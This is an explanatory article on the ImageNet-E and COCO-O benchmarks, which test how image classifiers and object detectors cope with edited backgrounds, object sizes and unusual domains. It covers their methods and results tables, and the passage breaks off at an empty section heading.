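# ImageNet-E and COCO-O: two tests of image recognition under changed conditions, co-authored by Yuefeng Chen

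## What problem were ImageNet-E and COCO-O made to solve, and what was Yuefeng Chen's part?

ImageNet-E and COCO-O are two sets of images for testing image-recognition systems. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba and several universities published both in 2023. ImageNet-E tests image classifiers, which assign one label (such as "goldfish") to a whole image. Its images are photographs in which the researchers changed the background, or the size, position or direction of the main object. COCO-O tests object detectors, which draw a box round each object in an image and label every box. Its images are sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and scenes in bad weather. Yuefeng Chen, a researcher at Alibaba, is the second author of both papers.

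Both tests address the worry that a vision model can do very well on standard test images but fail on pictures that people find easy.

### Classifiers, detectors and their scores

The standard test for classifiers comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that people labelled by hand in over 20,000 categories. Most research uses a subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, which was the basis of a yearly competition from 2010. All teams trained on the same images and were tested on the same unseen ones. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human.

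Those are top-5 errors. As the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) explains, a top-5 score gives credit if the right label is among the classifier's five most confident guesses. ImageNet-E uses the stricter top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's first guess is right.

Detectors are harder to score because they can go wrong in more ways. A detector may find a dog but call it a cat, put the box in the wrong place, miss the dog, or report a dog where there is none. Detectors are usually tested on COCO, a dataset with 80 categories of everyday things, and scored by mean average precision (mAP).

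The calculation starts with a single box. Its overlap with the true box is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together (two boxes of equal size that share two thirds of their area get 0.5). A correctly labelled box counts as a hit if this number passes a threshold. *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025) contrasts the older PASCAL VOC benchmark, which uses the single threshold 0.5, with COCO, which uses ten, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Next comes a trade-off. A detector that reports only its most confident boxes makes few false reports but misses many objects; one that reports everything misses less and errs more. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects found. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, for one category and one threshold. *HybriDLA* (2025) gives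 the final step, an average over all categories *C* and all thresholds *T*:

$$mAP = \frac{1}{|C|\,|T|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{t \in T} AP_{c,t}$$

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. The score is strict because the top thresholds require almost perfect boxes. The standard form of Faster R-CNN, a classic detector often used as a baseline in this work, scores about 37 on COCO.

### Why a high score can mislead

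A test set normally comes from the same source as the training set. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *COCO-O* that deep neural networks rely on this match, but that it hardly ever holds in real applications. Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind it is used on. Data that resembles the training data is called in-distribution, and data that differs from it systematically is called out-of-distribution.

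When the training and test sets match, a classifier can raise its score by using any pattern they share, even one unrelated to the object. If most photographs of birds include trees or grass, it can use that background to identify some of the birds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured this effect. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, removed the objects, and trained classifiers on what was left. These classifiers reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

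When researchers test a model on newly collected images, how far its score falls depends on who collected the images and how. Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's validation set, the labelled images that researchers use for testing, and found accuracy 11–14% lower on the new version. Other researchers then found statistical biases in how the new set was assembled, and estimated that correcting for them shrinks the drop to 3.6%. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) recount both results in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. Much of the original drop may therefore have come from the new test set rather than from a weakness in the models.

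### Earlier tests for classifiers, and the case for ImageNet-E

Four earlier tests form the background to ImageNet-E. The best known is ImageNet-C, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five strengths. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Robustness research had until then dealt largely with adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that somebody computes in order to fool a particular classifier. That is a worst case, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted an average. For a classifier *f*, an image *x* with the true label *y*, and a corruption *c* from a set *C*, they defined corruption robustness as

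$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

that is, the classifier's expected accuracy over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness is instead the lowest value of $P(f(x+\delta)=y)$ that any change $\delta$ below a fixed size can produce.

For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues went beyond damaged photographs and gathered 30,000 paintings, embroideries, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators had been told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". ResNet-50, a common classifier, gets 7.9% of ordinary images in the same 200 classes wrong and 63.9% of the renditions.

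For ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. For ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had crowdworkers take new, unedited photographs of objects in their own homes, with the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint chosen at random. ObjectNet contains 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's classes. On those 113 classes, classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40–45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

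In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to trace a drop in accuracy to a single attribute of the object, which these tests do not allow. They object that ObjectNet's images come from a different source than ImageNet's. When a classifier fails on a chair lying on its side in someone's bedroom, the cause may be the chair's angle or any other difference between a staged snapshot and an ImageNet photograph. This objection is fair for the overall drop in accuracy but weaker for comparisons within ObjectNet, because Barbu and colleagues recorded the rotation, background and viewpoint of every image.

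They object that pasting in ImageNet-9 leaves visible artefacts, so a classifier may fail because of those artefacts and not because of the new background. Xiao and colleagues controlled for this by comparing images whose new background came from a random class with images whose new background came from another picture of the same class. Both kinds have pasting artefacts. ResNet-50 scored 76.3% with random backgrounds and 82.3% with matching ones, so the random backgrounds lowered its accuracy by 6 points. The objection still has real force, because the same classifier scored 96.2% on the untouched photographs. Even with matching backgrounds, it lost about 14 points to pasting or to the loss of the particular original scene.

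ImageNet-E starts with an ImageNet photograph and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to blend an altered object or background into it. Li and colleagues can then compare a classifier's accuracy before and after the edit. They checked that the edited images stay close to ImageNet using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical measure of how far apart two collections of images are, where lower means closer. With random new backgrounds, ImageNet-E has an FID of 15.57, compared with 34.99 for ImageNet-9.

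The ImageNet-E paper describes its purpose as "model debugging". It says most work on robustness is top-down, trying new architectures or training methods. It proposes to work from the bottom up, starting with specific weaknesses in near-normal pictures. For example, a classifier might fail to recognise a bird over water if most birds in its training pictures were among trees. The aim is then to repair those weaknesses and raise ordinary accuracy as well.

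The ImageNet-E paper justifies this approach by citing earlier studies in which classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy were also more robust. Raw error rates fit that pattern. From AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, to ResNet-50, the error on ordinary images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and the error on corrupted images also fell. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the extra error caused by corruption barely changed between the two. The newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images. If anything, this strengthens the case for ImageNet-E, because if accuracy on corrupted images depends so much on ordinary accuracy, it makes sense to look for ordinary weaknesses.

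### Earlier tests for detectors, and the case for COCO-O

Researchers had built far fewer such tests for detectors. Many covered only road scenes, for work on self-driving cars. Others were based on PASCAL VOC, which is smaller than COCO, and had 6 to 20 categories.

The main exception was COCO-C. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to COCO's validation images. Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3 to 18.2 mAP, and most of the other detectors they tested also kept only about half of their score.

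Research groups had spent years comparing detectors on the same COCO images and keeping whatever scored higher. Mao and colleagues were suspicious of the reported improvements and set out to learn whether they were "credible or just over-fitting to the COCO test set". If a new design has made a detector better at finding dogs, it should also be somewhat better at finding cartoon dogs. If it isn't, the gain was probably specific to COCO's photographs.

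COCO-O tests over-fitting only loosely. A strict test would use new photographs of the same kind, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. A detector could fail on pencil sketches simply because it has never seen any, even if it hasn't over-fitted to the test images. COCO-O can still measure how much of a gain on COCO carries over to very different kinds of pictures, which is useful in itself.

For that purpose, the team collected 6,782 existing images from the web and annotated them using COCO's 80 categories. They chose not to generate images artificially because, they say, synthesis leaves noise or artefacts that make images less natural, and it has trouble changing an object's pose or shape. Software can add fog to a photograph of a dog, for example, but turning the dog into a cartoon requires changing its outline. The team also doubts that simulated corruptions approximate real conditions.

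Michaelis and colleagues found evidence against that last point. They tested detectors on driving scenes in rain, in snow and at night, and concluded that better results on their artificial corruptions go with better results in such natural conditions. (The fog in their comparison was itself synthetic.) COCO-C may therefore be a decent stand-in for real weather. But it has nothing comparable to a tattoo or an origami animal, so the argument for found images is much stronger in those cases.

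Of the two 2023 papers, ImageNet-E uses synthesised images, while COCO-O, which followed a few months later from a team with several of the same members, rejects synthesis. Each approach suits the test's aim. ImageNet-E needs pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, and only editing can supply those in large numbers. However, its change of "direction" turns the object within the picture and does not make a standing dog sit, which is the limit of synthesis that COCO-O describes. COCO-O has real variety in pose and shape but lacks such pairs. A tattoo of a dog differs from a photograph of one in colour, texture, outline and surface all at once, so a low score cannot show which difference caused the errors. The COCO-O team reports an FID distance of 132 from ordinary COCO images, against 41 for COCO-C, and presents the large distance as a merit, which reflects the difference in aim.

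### Chen and the Alibaba group

Chen is the second author of both papers. The first authors are Xiaodan Li for ImageNet-E and Xiaofeng Mao for COCO-O, both of Alibaba. The ImageNet-E paper also lists Chen as one of two corresponding authors, who answer for a paper to editors and readers. The other is Shuhui Wang of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The COCO-O paper marks no corresponding author but prints e-mail addresses only for Mao and Chen. Yao Zhu, Rong Zhang and Hui Xue also worked on both papers. We can't tell from author order or corresponding-author status who had which idea, so the aims described above are credited to the two teams and not to Chen personally.

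The group had worked on robustness for some time before building its own tests. In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021), Mao, Qi and colleagues, with Chen as third author and Li as fourth, studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They found that some popular design changes kept ordinary accuracy high but made the network much easier to fool. One model, PVT-Small, got only 26.6% of adversarially altered images right, 14.1 points below the older DeiT-S. They then assembled a network from the components that had held up best and tested it on other researchers' benchmarks, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

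Much of this work ended up in EasyRobust, an open-source library that also hosts both benchmarks. In *EasyRobust*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the library as a toolkit for training and evaluating robust vision models, and name adversarial attacks and distribution shift as the two main situations in which machine vision falls short of human perception. The library includes ready-made versions of many robust training methods, more than 30 trained models, and tools for inspecting what a model attends to. In a worked example in its documentation, a standard ResNet-50 has a top-1 accuracy of 76.1% on ImageNet's validation images, 63.2% on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt version, 39.2% on ImageNet-C, 36.2% on ImageNet-R, and 24.1% on a set of sketches.

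## How does ImageNet-E edit objects, and which classifiers cope best?

Every edit in ImageNet-E depends on a mask, which marks the pixels of a photograph that belong to the object. Li and colleagues took their masks from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that includes them. They kept only animal classes such as dogs, fish and birds, because animals more often appear in uncluttered surroundings. That left 4,352 photographs in 373 classes. They edited each photograph in 11 ways, producing 47,872 images.

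Five of the edits change the background, four change the object's size, one changes its position and one changes its direction. One of the background edits is a control that should change nothing important, so the average drops given below cover the other ten edits.

### From photograph to edited picture

To change an object's size, position or direction, the team first cuts the object out and fills the hole by inpainting, in which a neural network generates plausible background for a missing area. Then they rescale, shift or rotate the object together with its mask. Pasting the object straight back would look unnatural, and the inpainting often leaves flaws of its own, so they use a diffusion model to blend the object and the background.

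A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. Training takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number *t* grows, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks towards zero, so the picture fades into noise. The network learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$. It can then make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step.

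ImageNet-E's editing tool does not start from pure noise, because the new picture has to resemble the old one. For size, position and direction, it adds only 25 steps of noise to the filled-in background and then removes it. After each step, it puts the edited object back in, with a matching amount of noise:

$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x^{o}_{t-1} + (1-M) \odot x^{b}_{t-1}$$

Here $x^o$ is the picture with the object, $x^b$ is the background, and the mask *M* is 1 inside the object and 0 outside. The network processes both parts together, so it can adjust the background to fit the object's edge.

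Background edits need no inpainting, because the object stays where it is. The model redraws everything around it from 50 steps of noise, and a guiding term steers the new background towards simpler or busier texture. Li and colleagues expected objects to be easier to recognise against simple backgrounds. To test this they needed a measure of complexity that shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower it. They used the Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves of different fineness, and added up the strengths of all the waves:

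$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum \left|\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}(x))\right|$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\mathcal{A}$ extracts the amplitude, or strength, of each wave. Dense foliage, for example, gives a higher sum than a plain wall. In the team's comparison, counting only the finest waves produced noisy backgrounds rather than complex ones.

The number λ sets the direction and strength of the guidance. A value of −20 makes the background simpler, and 20 makes it more complex. A further setting, "20-adv", has the same strength but steers the background to increase the error of a separate classifier, so it is a mild adversarial attack and does not measure complexity. Another edit uses the background of a randomly chosen ImageNet picture.

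The four size edits make the object as large as will fit, or shrink it to 10%, 8% or 5% of the image. The direction edit rotates it within the picture by a random angle.

### How close the edits stay to ImageNet

ImageNet-E's low FID of 15.57 applies only to the random backgrounds. For size edits, Li and colleagues report 32.59, which is much better than the 50.64 they got from plain pasting but close to ImageNet-9's 34.99. The higher score may not be due to poor blending, since a set of shrunken animals would differ from ordinary photographs however well it was edited. Still, the claim that the pictures stay close to ImageNet has better support for backgrounds than for sizes.

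The team also ran two methods for detecting out-of-distribution images, and both gave the edited pictures much the same scores as ordinary ones. Recalibrating a network to the statistics of its test images usually raises accuracy when those images differ from the training data, but it barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy, which went from 79.34% to 79.33% on complex backgrounds and from 65.21% to 65.14% on moved objects.

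The control edit sets λ to 0, so the model adds noise and removes it without any guidance. ResNet-50 loses 1.97 points on this edit, and losses across the 14 classifiers with ordinary supervised training in the main results range from 0.69 to 2.11 points. Li and colleagues call the loss negligible next to the effect of the real edits, which is fair for these networks on most edits but not for CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions. Zero-shot CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, loses 4.88 points on the control.

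In a later, unrelated study of pasted backgrounds, *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) applied a stricter standard. Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800, or one percentage point. Only four of the 14 supervised classifiers would meet a one-point limit on ImageNet-E's control. That control also doesn't involve removing an object, inpainting the hole and putting the object back unchanged, so we don't know how much of the loss on size, position and direction comes from flaws in the inpainting.

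The results for simple backgrounds are another reason for caution, because simplifying the background also lowers accuracy. ResNet-50 loses 7.30 points with a simpler background and 13.35 with a more complex one. Across the 14 supervised classifiers, the average losses are 5.9 and 8.5 points. Complexity does matter, but most of the loss seems to come from changing the background at all. The classifiers may have relied on details of the original scene, or the redrawing may have introduced flaws. ResNet-50 also gets 92.69% of the unedited photographs right, so an edit can lower its score much more than it can raise it.

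### Size, position and type of network

The paper's best-known result is a 9.23-point average drop from what its abstract calls "a small change in the background". That figure is for λ = 20 and covers the seven smaller networks in the main table. Including their seven larger counterparts brings the average drop to 8.52 points. Shrinking the object to 5% of the image causes an average drop of 18.34 points for the seven smaller networks and 17.3 for all fourteen.

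These figures also depend on the photographs and the classifiers. *ObjectCompose* (2024) tested the simple, complex and adversarial background edits on seven classifiers with an average starting accuracy of 97.7%. Accuracy fell by only 2.21, 2.52 and 7.50 points, respectively.

The table gives accuracy on the unedited photographs in per cent and the drops in percentage points. ViT and Swin are vision transformers. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image, and ConvNeXt is the newer design. T, S and B stand for tiny, small and base.

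| Classifier | Unedited accuracy | Control | Complex background | Object at 5% | Moved | Rotated | Average of ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69 | 1.97 | 13.35 | 21.26 | 26.46 | 25.12 | 15.72 |
| ViT-B | 95.38 | 0.83 | 8.43 | 14.51 | 18.82 | 14.95 | 11.05 |
| Swin-S | 96.21 | 1.13 | 7.33 | 14.16 | 17.35 | 13.42 | 10.20 |
| Swin-B | 95.96 | 0.79 | 6.23 | 12.34 | 15.38 | 12.60 | 8.99 |
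| ConvNeXt-T | 96.07 | 1.43 | 6.26 | 12.76 | 15.71 | 15.78 | 9.32 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42 | 0.69 | 4.86 | 9.47 | 12.40 | 13.01 | 7.26 |
| CLIP ViT-B, zero-shot | 80.01 | 4.88 | 15.28 | 25.31 | 28.87 | 21.57 | 19.06 |
| CLIP ViT-B, fine-tuned | 93.68 | 2.17 | 11.83 | 23.32 | 28.56 | 22.00 | 18.30 |

Moving a large object changes little, so Li and colleagues moved objects they had already shrunk to 5% of the image. ResNet-50's 26.46-point drop in accuracy on moved objects therefore includes the 21.26 points it loses from shrinking. The new position adds only 5.2 points for ResNet-50 and 2.9 for ConvNeXt-B. As a result, the ten-edit average counts the effect of small size twice. It also includes the adversarial background, which lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.92 points. Moving, rotating and the adversarial background together account for just over half of ResNet-50's average drop.

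Small objects are still harder for newer systems. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and all of them found more targets when the targets were larger. But GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 can find half of the targets at a far smaller size than Gemini 2.5 can.

Li and colleagues found that the larger network had the smaller average drop in all seven pairs from the same family. For example, the average drop is 10.20 points for Swin-S and 8.99 for the larger Swin-B, even though Swin-B is slightly less accurate on the unedited photographs. (In the paper's text, the team describes these two numbers as results for λ = 20, but in its table they are averages over ten edits. At λ = 20 the drops are 7.33 and 6.23.) The team suggests that even larger networks may do better.

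However, size matters less than the choice of network. ResNet-101 is larger than ResNet-50 but loses only half a point less, at 15.21 points, while ConvNeXt-T loses 9.32. Some of the newer networks' advantage may come from training, because newer architectures usually come with newer training methods. With a better standard training recipe, which includes many routine alterations of the training images, the same ResNet-50 architecture loses 11.82 points, 3.9 fewer than before.

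The evidence for self-attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate the parts of an image, is also weaker than it seems. Li and colleagues report that their hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer reduces the drop by 1.04 points compared with "the original RN50". Their appendix shows that this baseline is a variant called ResNet-50d, which drops 11.00 points to the hybrid's 9.96, and not the ResNet-50 that drops 15.72. The appendix also lists a ViT-S that drops 14.61 points, while the ViT-S in the main table drops 13.17. If two versions of one design can differ by 1.4 points, a one-point gain is weak evidence that self-attention helps.

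### Pretraining and the puzzle of CLIP

Pretraining with masked autoencoding gives one of the clearer gains. The network receives only 25% of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct the rest. ViT-B drops 9.05 points with this pretraining followed by ordinary training on ImageNet, and 11.05 without the pretraining (the paper's text gives 10.62, but the individual results in its table average 11.05). Two other methods that pretrain without labels, SimMIM and MoCo-v3, reduce the drop to 9.82 and 10.35.

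In Noisy Student training, one network labels extra images and another learns from them under added noise. This barely changes the accuracy drop of EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, which goes from 16.12 to 16.07 points, but it cuts the larger B7's drop from 10.16 to 8.06. The largest model in the family, EfficientNet-L2, loses only 4.85 points, the best average in the paper's tables. Li and colleagues tested L2 only with Noisy Student training, so the effects of its size and the extra data can't be separated. Image resolution explains little of L2's advantage, because the same model loses only 5.30 points with smaller input images.

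CLIP does much worse on ImageNet-E than earlier work would suggest. That work had found it unusually robust to distribution shift, and more so before fine-tuning on ImageNet than after. On ImageNet-E, the ViT-B version of CLIP loses 19.06 points zero-shot and 18.30 after fine-tuning, while the ordinary ViT-B loses 11.05. Li and colleagues take the smaller loss after fine-tuning as a sign that ImageNet-E is close to ImageNet, where fine-tuning also helps. They also suspect that CLIP "has spared some capacity" for out-of-distribution images, leaving less for ordinary ones.

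The control result complicates both conclusions. Zero-shot CLIP loses 4.88 points when the diffusion model redraws the background without guidance, compared with 2.17 for fine-tuned CLIP and 0.83 for ViT-B. Subtracting these from the average losses leaves 14.2 points for zero-shot CLIP, 16.1 for fine-tuned CLIP and 10.2 for ViT-B, which reverses the order of the two CLIP versions. This correction is rough, because the losses may not simply add up and the control does not match the size edits exactly. But the original gap between the two versions was less than a point, so it was weak evidence. Raw accuracy supports the first conclusion better. Fine-tuning raises CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-E from 62.1% to 77.2%, while it lowers accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.6% to 65.0%.

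Even after the correction, CLIP remains about four points behind ViT-B, and that gap still needs an explanation. Nobody measured capacity in these experiments. A larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14 with higher-resolution input, loses 15.02 points zero-shot but only 8.47 after fine-tuning. That fits the idea that a larger network has enough capacity for both kinds of image, but it also fits the simpler explanation that larger networks generally do better on this test.

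Another possibility is that learning from captions, which often describe a whole scene, makes a model depend more on backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that two image encoders pretrained with captions lost 18 to 19 points on ImageNet-9's random backgrounds. They lost about 7 points even when the new background came from the same class, so the change of class explains only the other 11 or 12.

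### Training meant to make classifiers robust

Adversarial training makes ResNet-50 worse on this test. Its average drop in accuracy rises from 15.72 to 18.99 points, and its starting accuracy is already more than ten points lower. Stronger alterations during training do more damage. The exception is simpler backgrounds, where the adversarially trained network loses 4.75 points and the plain one loses 7.30.

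Stylised training repaints the training images in other styles so that the network relies less on texture and more on shape. It improves results on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-E the average drop is 16.98 points. Much of the drop comes from small objects. With the object at 5% of the image, the stylised network loses 24.23 points and the plain one 21.26. Li and colleagues examined individual mistakes with heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. In one case the heat map highlighted the right object, a sea urchin, but the stylised network labelled it an acorn. The two have similar outlines, and the team suggests that the network made too little use of the texture that distinguishes them. A method that trains on both shape and texture had a smaller average drop, 14.22 points.

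In extra tests with patterned backgrounds, the results depend heavily on the pattern. Plain ResNet-50 loses more than the stylised version against leopard print (35.52 points versus 28.83), but less against the eight trigrams, a traditional Chinese emblem (28.37 versus 42.83). Against the trigrams, the stylised version labels a goldfish as a dishwasher. The adversarially trained network loses 56.91 points against leopard print. The network with the better standard recipe loses less than plain ResNet-50 on all four patterns tested.

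### The repair experiment and the test's limits

Li and colleagues tried to improve a classifier only once, in what they call a "toy example". Because ResNet-50 was sensitive to backgrounds, they randomly swapped the backgrounds of objects during training. Although only 8,781 training images had the necessary masks, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.0%. It also rose on every other test they tried, for example from 39.6% to 40.7% on ImageNet-R and from 27.5% to 29.4% on sketches.

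Accuracy on ImageNet-E rose from 83.7% to 85.0%, a slightly smaller gain than on ImageNet itself. The gain is useful, but it does not show that the repair fixed the weakness it targeted. If the network had become much less sensitive to backgrounds, its accuracy should have risen more on the edited images than on ordinary ones. The paper also does not specify whether the two networks were otherwise trained the same way.

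It is unclear where the 83.7% comes from, because ResNet-50's accuracy in the main results averages about 78% over all 11 edits. The repair experiment may have used a different version of the network or only some of the edits. ResNet-50's accuracy on the four non-adversarial background edits happens to average exactly 83.7%.

The paper notes that the method needs a mask for every object and can only be as good as its diffusion model. The main test has only animals because that model produced poor images of people. To test the findings more widely, Li and colleagues also edited all 10,919 validation images in ImageNet-S, which cover 919 classes. The larger network again did better in every pair. The drops for the seven smaller networks were bigger than on animals, at 12.22 points for backgrounds and 22.21 for objects at 5% of the image. Other kinds of object may be harder to recognise after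 such edits, but this larger set also includes the classes that the team had left out of the main test to protect image quality.

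## How does COCO-O test detectors, and what makes them robust?

Mao and colleagues collected COCO-O's images through web searches that combined a type of picture with the names of COCO's 80 categories. A search for "cartoon dog" mostly returns pictures of a single large dog in the centre, where it is easy to find, so the team also searched for phrases such as "cartoon dog car" to get busier scenes. The 6,782 images contain 26,624 labelled boxes.

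The team chose six types of picture, or domains, to represent six levels of detail. From most to least detailed, they are bad weather, paintings, handmade objects (such as toys, origami and sculptures), cartoons, tattoos and sketches. A photograph of a car in snow still has most of the car's colour and texture, while a line drawing has only its outline. There are about twice as many cartoons as pictures of any other type, but each domain counts equally in the overall average score.

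Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone falls from 37.4 mAP on COCO to 16.4 on COCO-O, a relative drop of 56.1% (the paper's abstract gives 55.7%). Its domain scores follow the intended order: 25.1 in bad weather, 23.3 on paintings, 16.3 on handmade objects, 13.9 on cartoons, 10.1 on tattoos and 9.8 on sketches.

Some of the drop may have causes other than style. COCO-O has no comparison set of ordinary photographs found through the same kind of search, which would show how much the searching and labelling contribute. COCO-O also has about 5% more images with only one object than COCO. When the team removed some of these images, Faster R-CNN's score stayed between 16.3 and 16.5.

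### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

Detectors that do better on COCO usually do better on COCO-O too, so a high COCO-O score may only reflect a good detector. Effective robustness is an attempt to subtract that part. Taori and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in 2020. For COCO-O, Mao and colleagues took 11 classic detectors and fitted a straight line to their scores on the two datasets. The line has a slope of 0.45, and a detector's effective robustness (ER) is its height above the line:

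$$\mathrm{ER} = \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}} - 0.45 \times \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

For Faster R-CNN this is 16.4 − 0.45 × 37.4, or about −0.4. For EVA, which has about a billion parameters and came first on COCO-O, it is 57.8 − 0.45 × 64.2, or about 28.9. The formula has no constant term, so the expected result for every detector is 45% of its COCO score, whereas EVA keeps 90%.

Small differences in effective robustness mean little. The line is based on only 11 detectors, and Mao and colleagues report that COCO-O scores follow COCO scores less closely than COCO-C scores do. They consider this a merit because it means COCO-O measures something that COCO does not, but it also makes the line a less precise predictor of a detector's COCO-O score. EVA's expected score is also an extrapolation, since none of the 11 detectors scored above 51.6 on COCO.

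### The baseline problem for zero-shot detectors

GLIP learned to match regions of images with phrases, so it can look for COCO's categories without having trained on COCO. Its larger version, GLIP-L, scores 51.4 on COCO and ranks 25th among the 53 recent detectors that Mao and colleagues compared. On COCO-O it scores 48.0 and comes third, with an effective robustness of +24.9.

COCO is in-distribution for the 11 classic detectors but not for GLIP. A detector that has not trained on COCO tends to score lower on it, so the line predicts a lower COCO-O score and the detector looks more robust.

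Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed how misleading this can be for classifiers. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. With ImageNet as the baseline, the YFCC models seemed more robust. With a test set drawn from YFCC as the baseline, the ImageNet models did. Shi and colleagues therefore proposed using both baselines at once. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are a model's accuracies on the two baseline test sets, they predict its accuracy *p* on out-of-distribution images from

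$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = w_1 \operatorname{logit}(a_1) + w_2 \operatorname{logit}(a_2) + b$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and they fit $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ to many models. Effective robustness is then the actual accuracy minus the predicted one.

For CLIP models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points with one baseline to zero with two. But ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION still had 7.5 points, down from 39.8, on ImageNet-R, which inspired most of COCO-O's domains. The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it cannot be used on models whose training data is private.

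GLIP-L's low COCO score can explain only part of its result. Even if training on COCO had raised its COCO score to EVA's 64.2 and left its COCO-O score unchanged, its effective robustness would still be about +19. A second baseline could lower this further, because GLIP-L would probably do well on images like those it trained on.

Other researchers have kept using the single baseline. Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, applied the 0.45 formula to three zero-shot detectors. The best, Grounding DINO, scored 48.4 on COCO and 41.5 on COCO-O, an effective robustness of +19.7. But for each image they gave the detector only the categories present in that image, so it could not report an object from an absent category. These scores are therefore not comparable with those of Mao and colleagues.

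### Backbone, neck and head

Most detectors have three parts. The backbone turns the image into features, the neck combines features from different scales so the detector can find both large and small objects, and the head predicts labels and boxes. Mao and colleagues changed one part of Faster R-CNN at a time. They also varied the pretraining, with ResNet-50 as the backbone throughout. The standard version has a neck called FPN and a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-category subset.

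| Change to the standard Faster R-CNN | COCO mAP | COCO-O mAP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.41 |
| Backbone: ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 19.1 | +1.37 |
| Backbone: Swin-T | 42.5 | 21.1 | +1.94 |
| Backbone: PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.33 |
| Neck: PAFPN | 37.5 | 16.8 | −0.13 |
| Neck: NAS-FPN | 38.0 | 15.1 | −2.00 |
| Head: Cascade | 40.3 | 18.2 | +0.02 |
| Head: Double-Head | 40.0 | 18.6 | +0.62 |
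| No pretraining | 37.2 | 16.1 | −0.65 |
| Pretraining: SwAV | 38.6 | 15.5 | −1.9 |
| Pretraining: ImageNet-21K | 38.9 | 18.7 | +1.20 |
| Pretraining: ImageNet-1K, then Objects365 | 42.1 | 19.3 | +0.32 |

The largest gain comes from switching to PVTv2-B2, a vision transformer, which adds 8.5 mAP to Faster R-CNN's score on COCO-O. The line predicts 3.7 of those points from the detector's better COCO score, and the other 4.7 are a gain in effective robustness. Half of the gain comes from bad weather and paintings, where the score rises by more than 12 points, compared with only 2.9 on tattoos. The same swap adds 8.6 mAP in RetinaNet, another classic detector.

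New heads add between 0.8 and 2.2 mAP, about as much as expected from their better COCO scores. One of the two new necks makes almost no difference, and the other, NAS-FPN, makes the detector less robust.

A larger backbone of the same design makes a detector more robust. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 raises effective robustness by 1.8 points in Faster R-CNN and 1.5 in RetinaNet. In Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, going from PVTv2-B2 to the larger B5 raises effective robustness from +4.52 to +6.85. Across different designs, size predicts robustness poorly, as it did for classifiers on ImageNet-E. Cascade Mask R-CNN with the large Swin-B backbone gets 51.9 on COCO but only 25.5 on COCO-O, an effective robustness of +2.18. Even with extra training data, the same detector with the very large MViTv2-H backbone reaches only +5.62.

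### Pretraining and extra data

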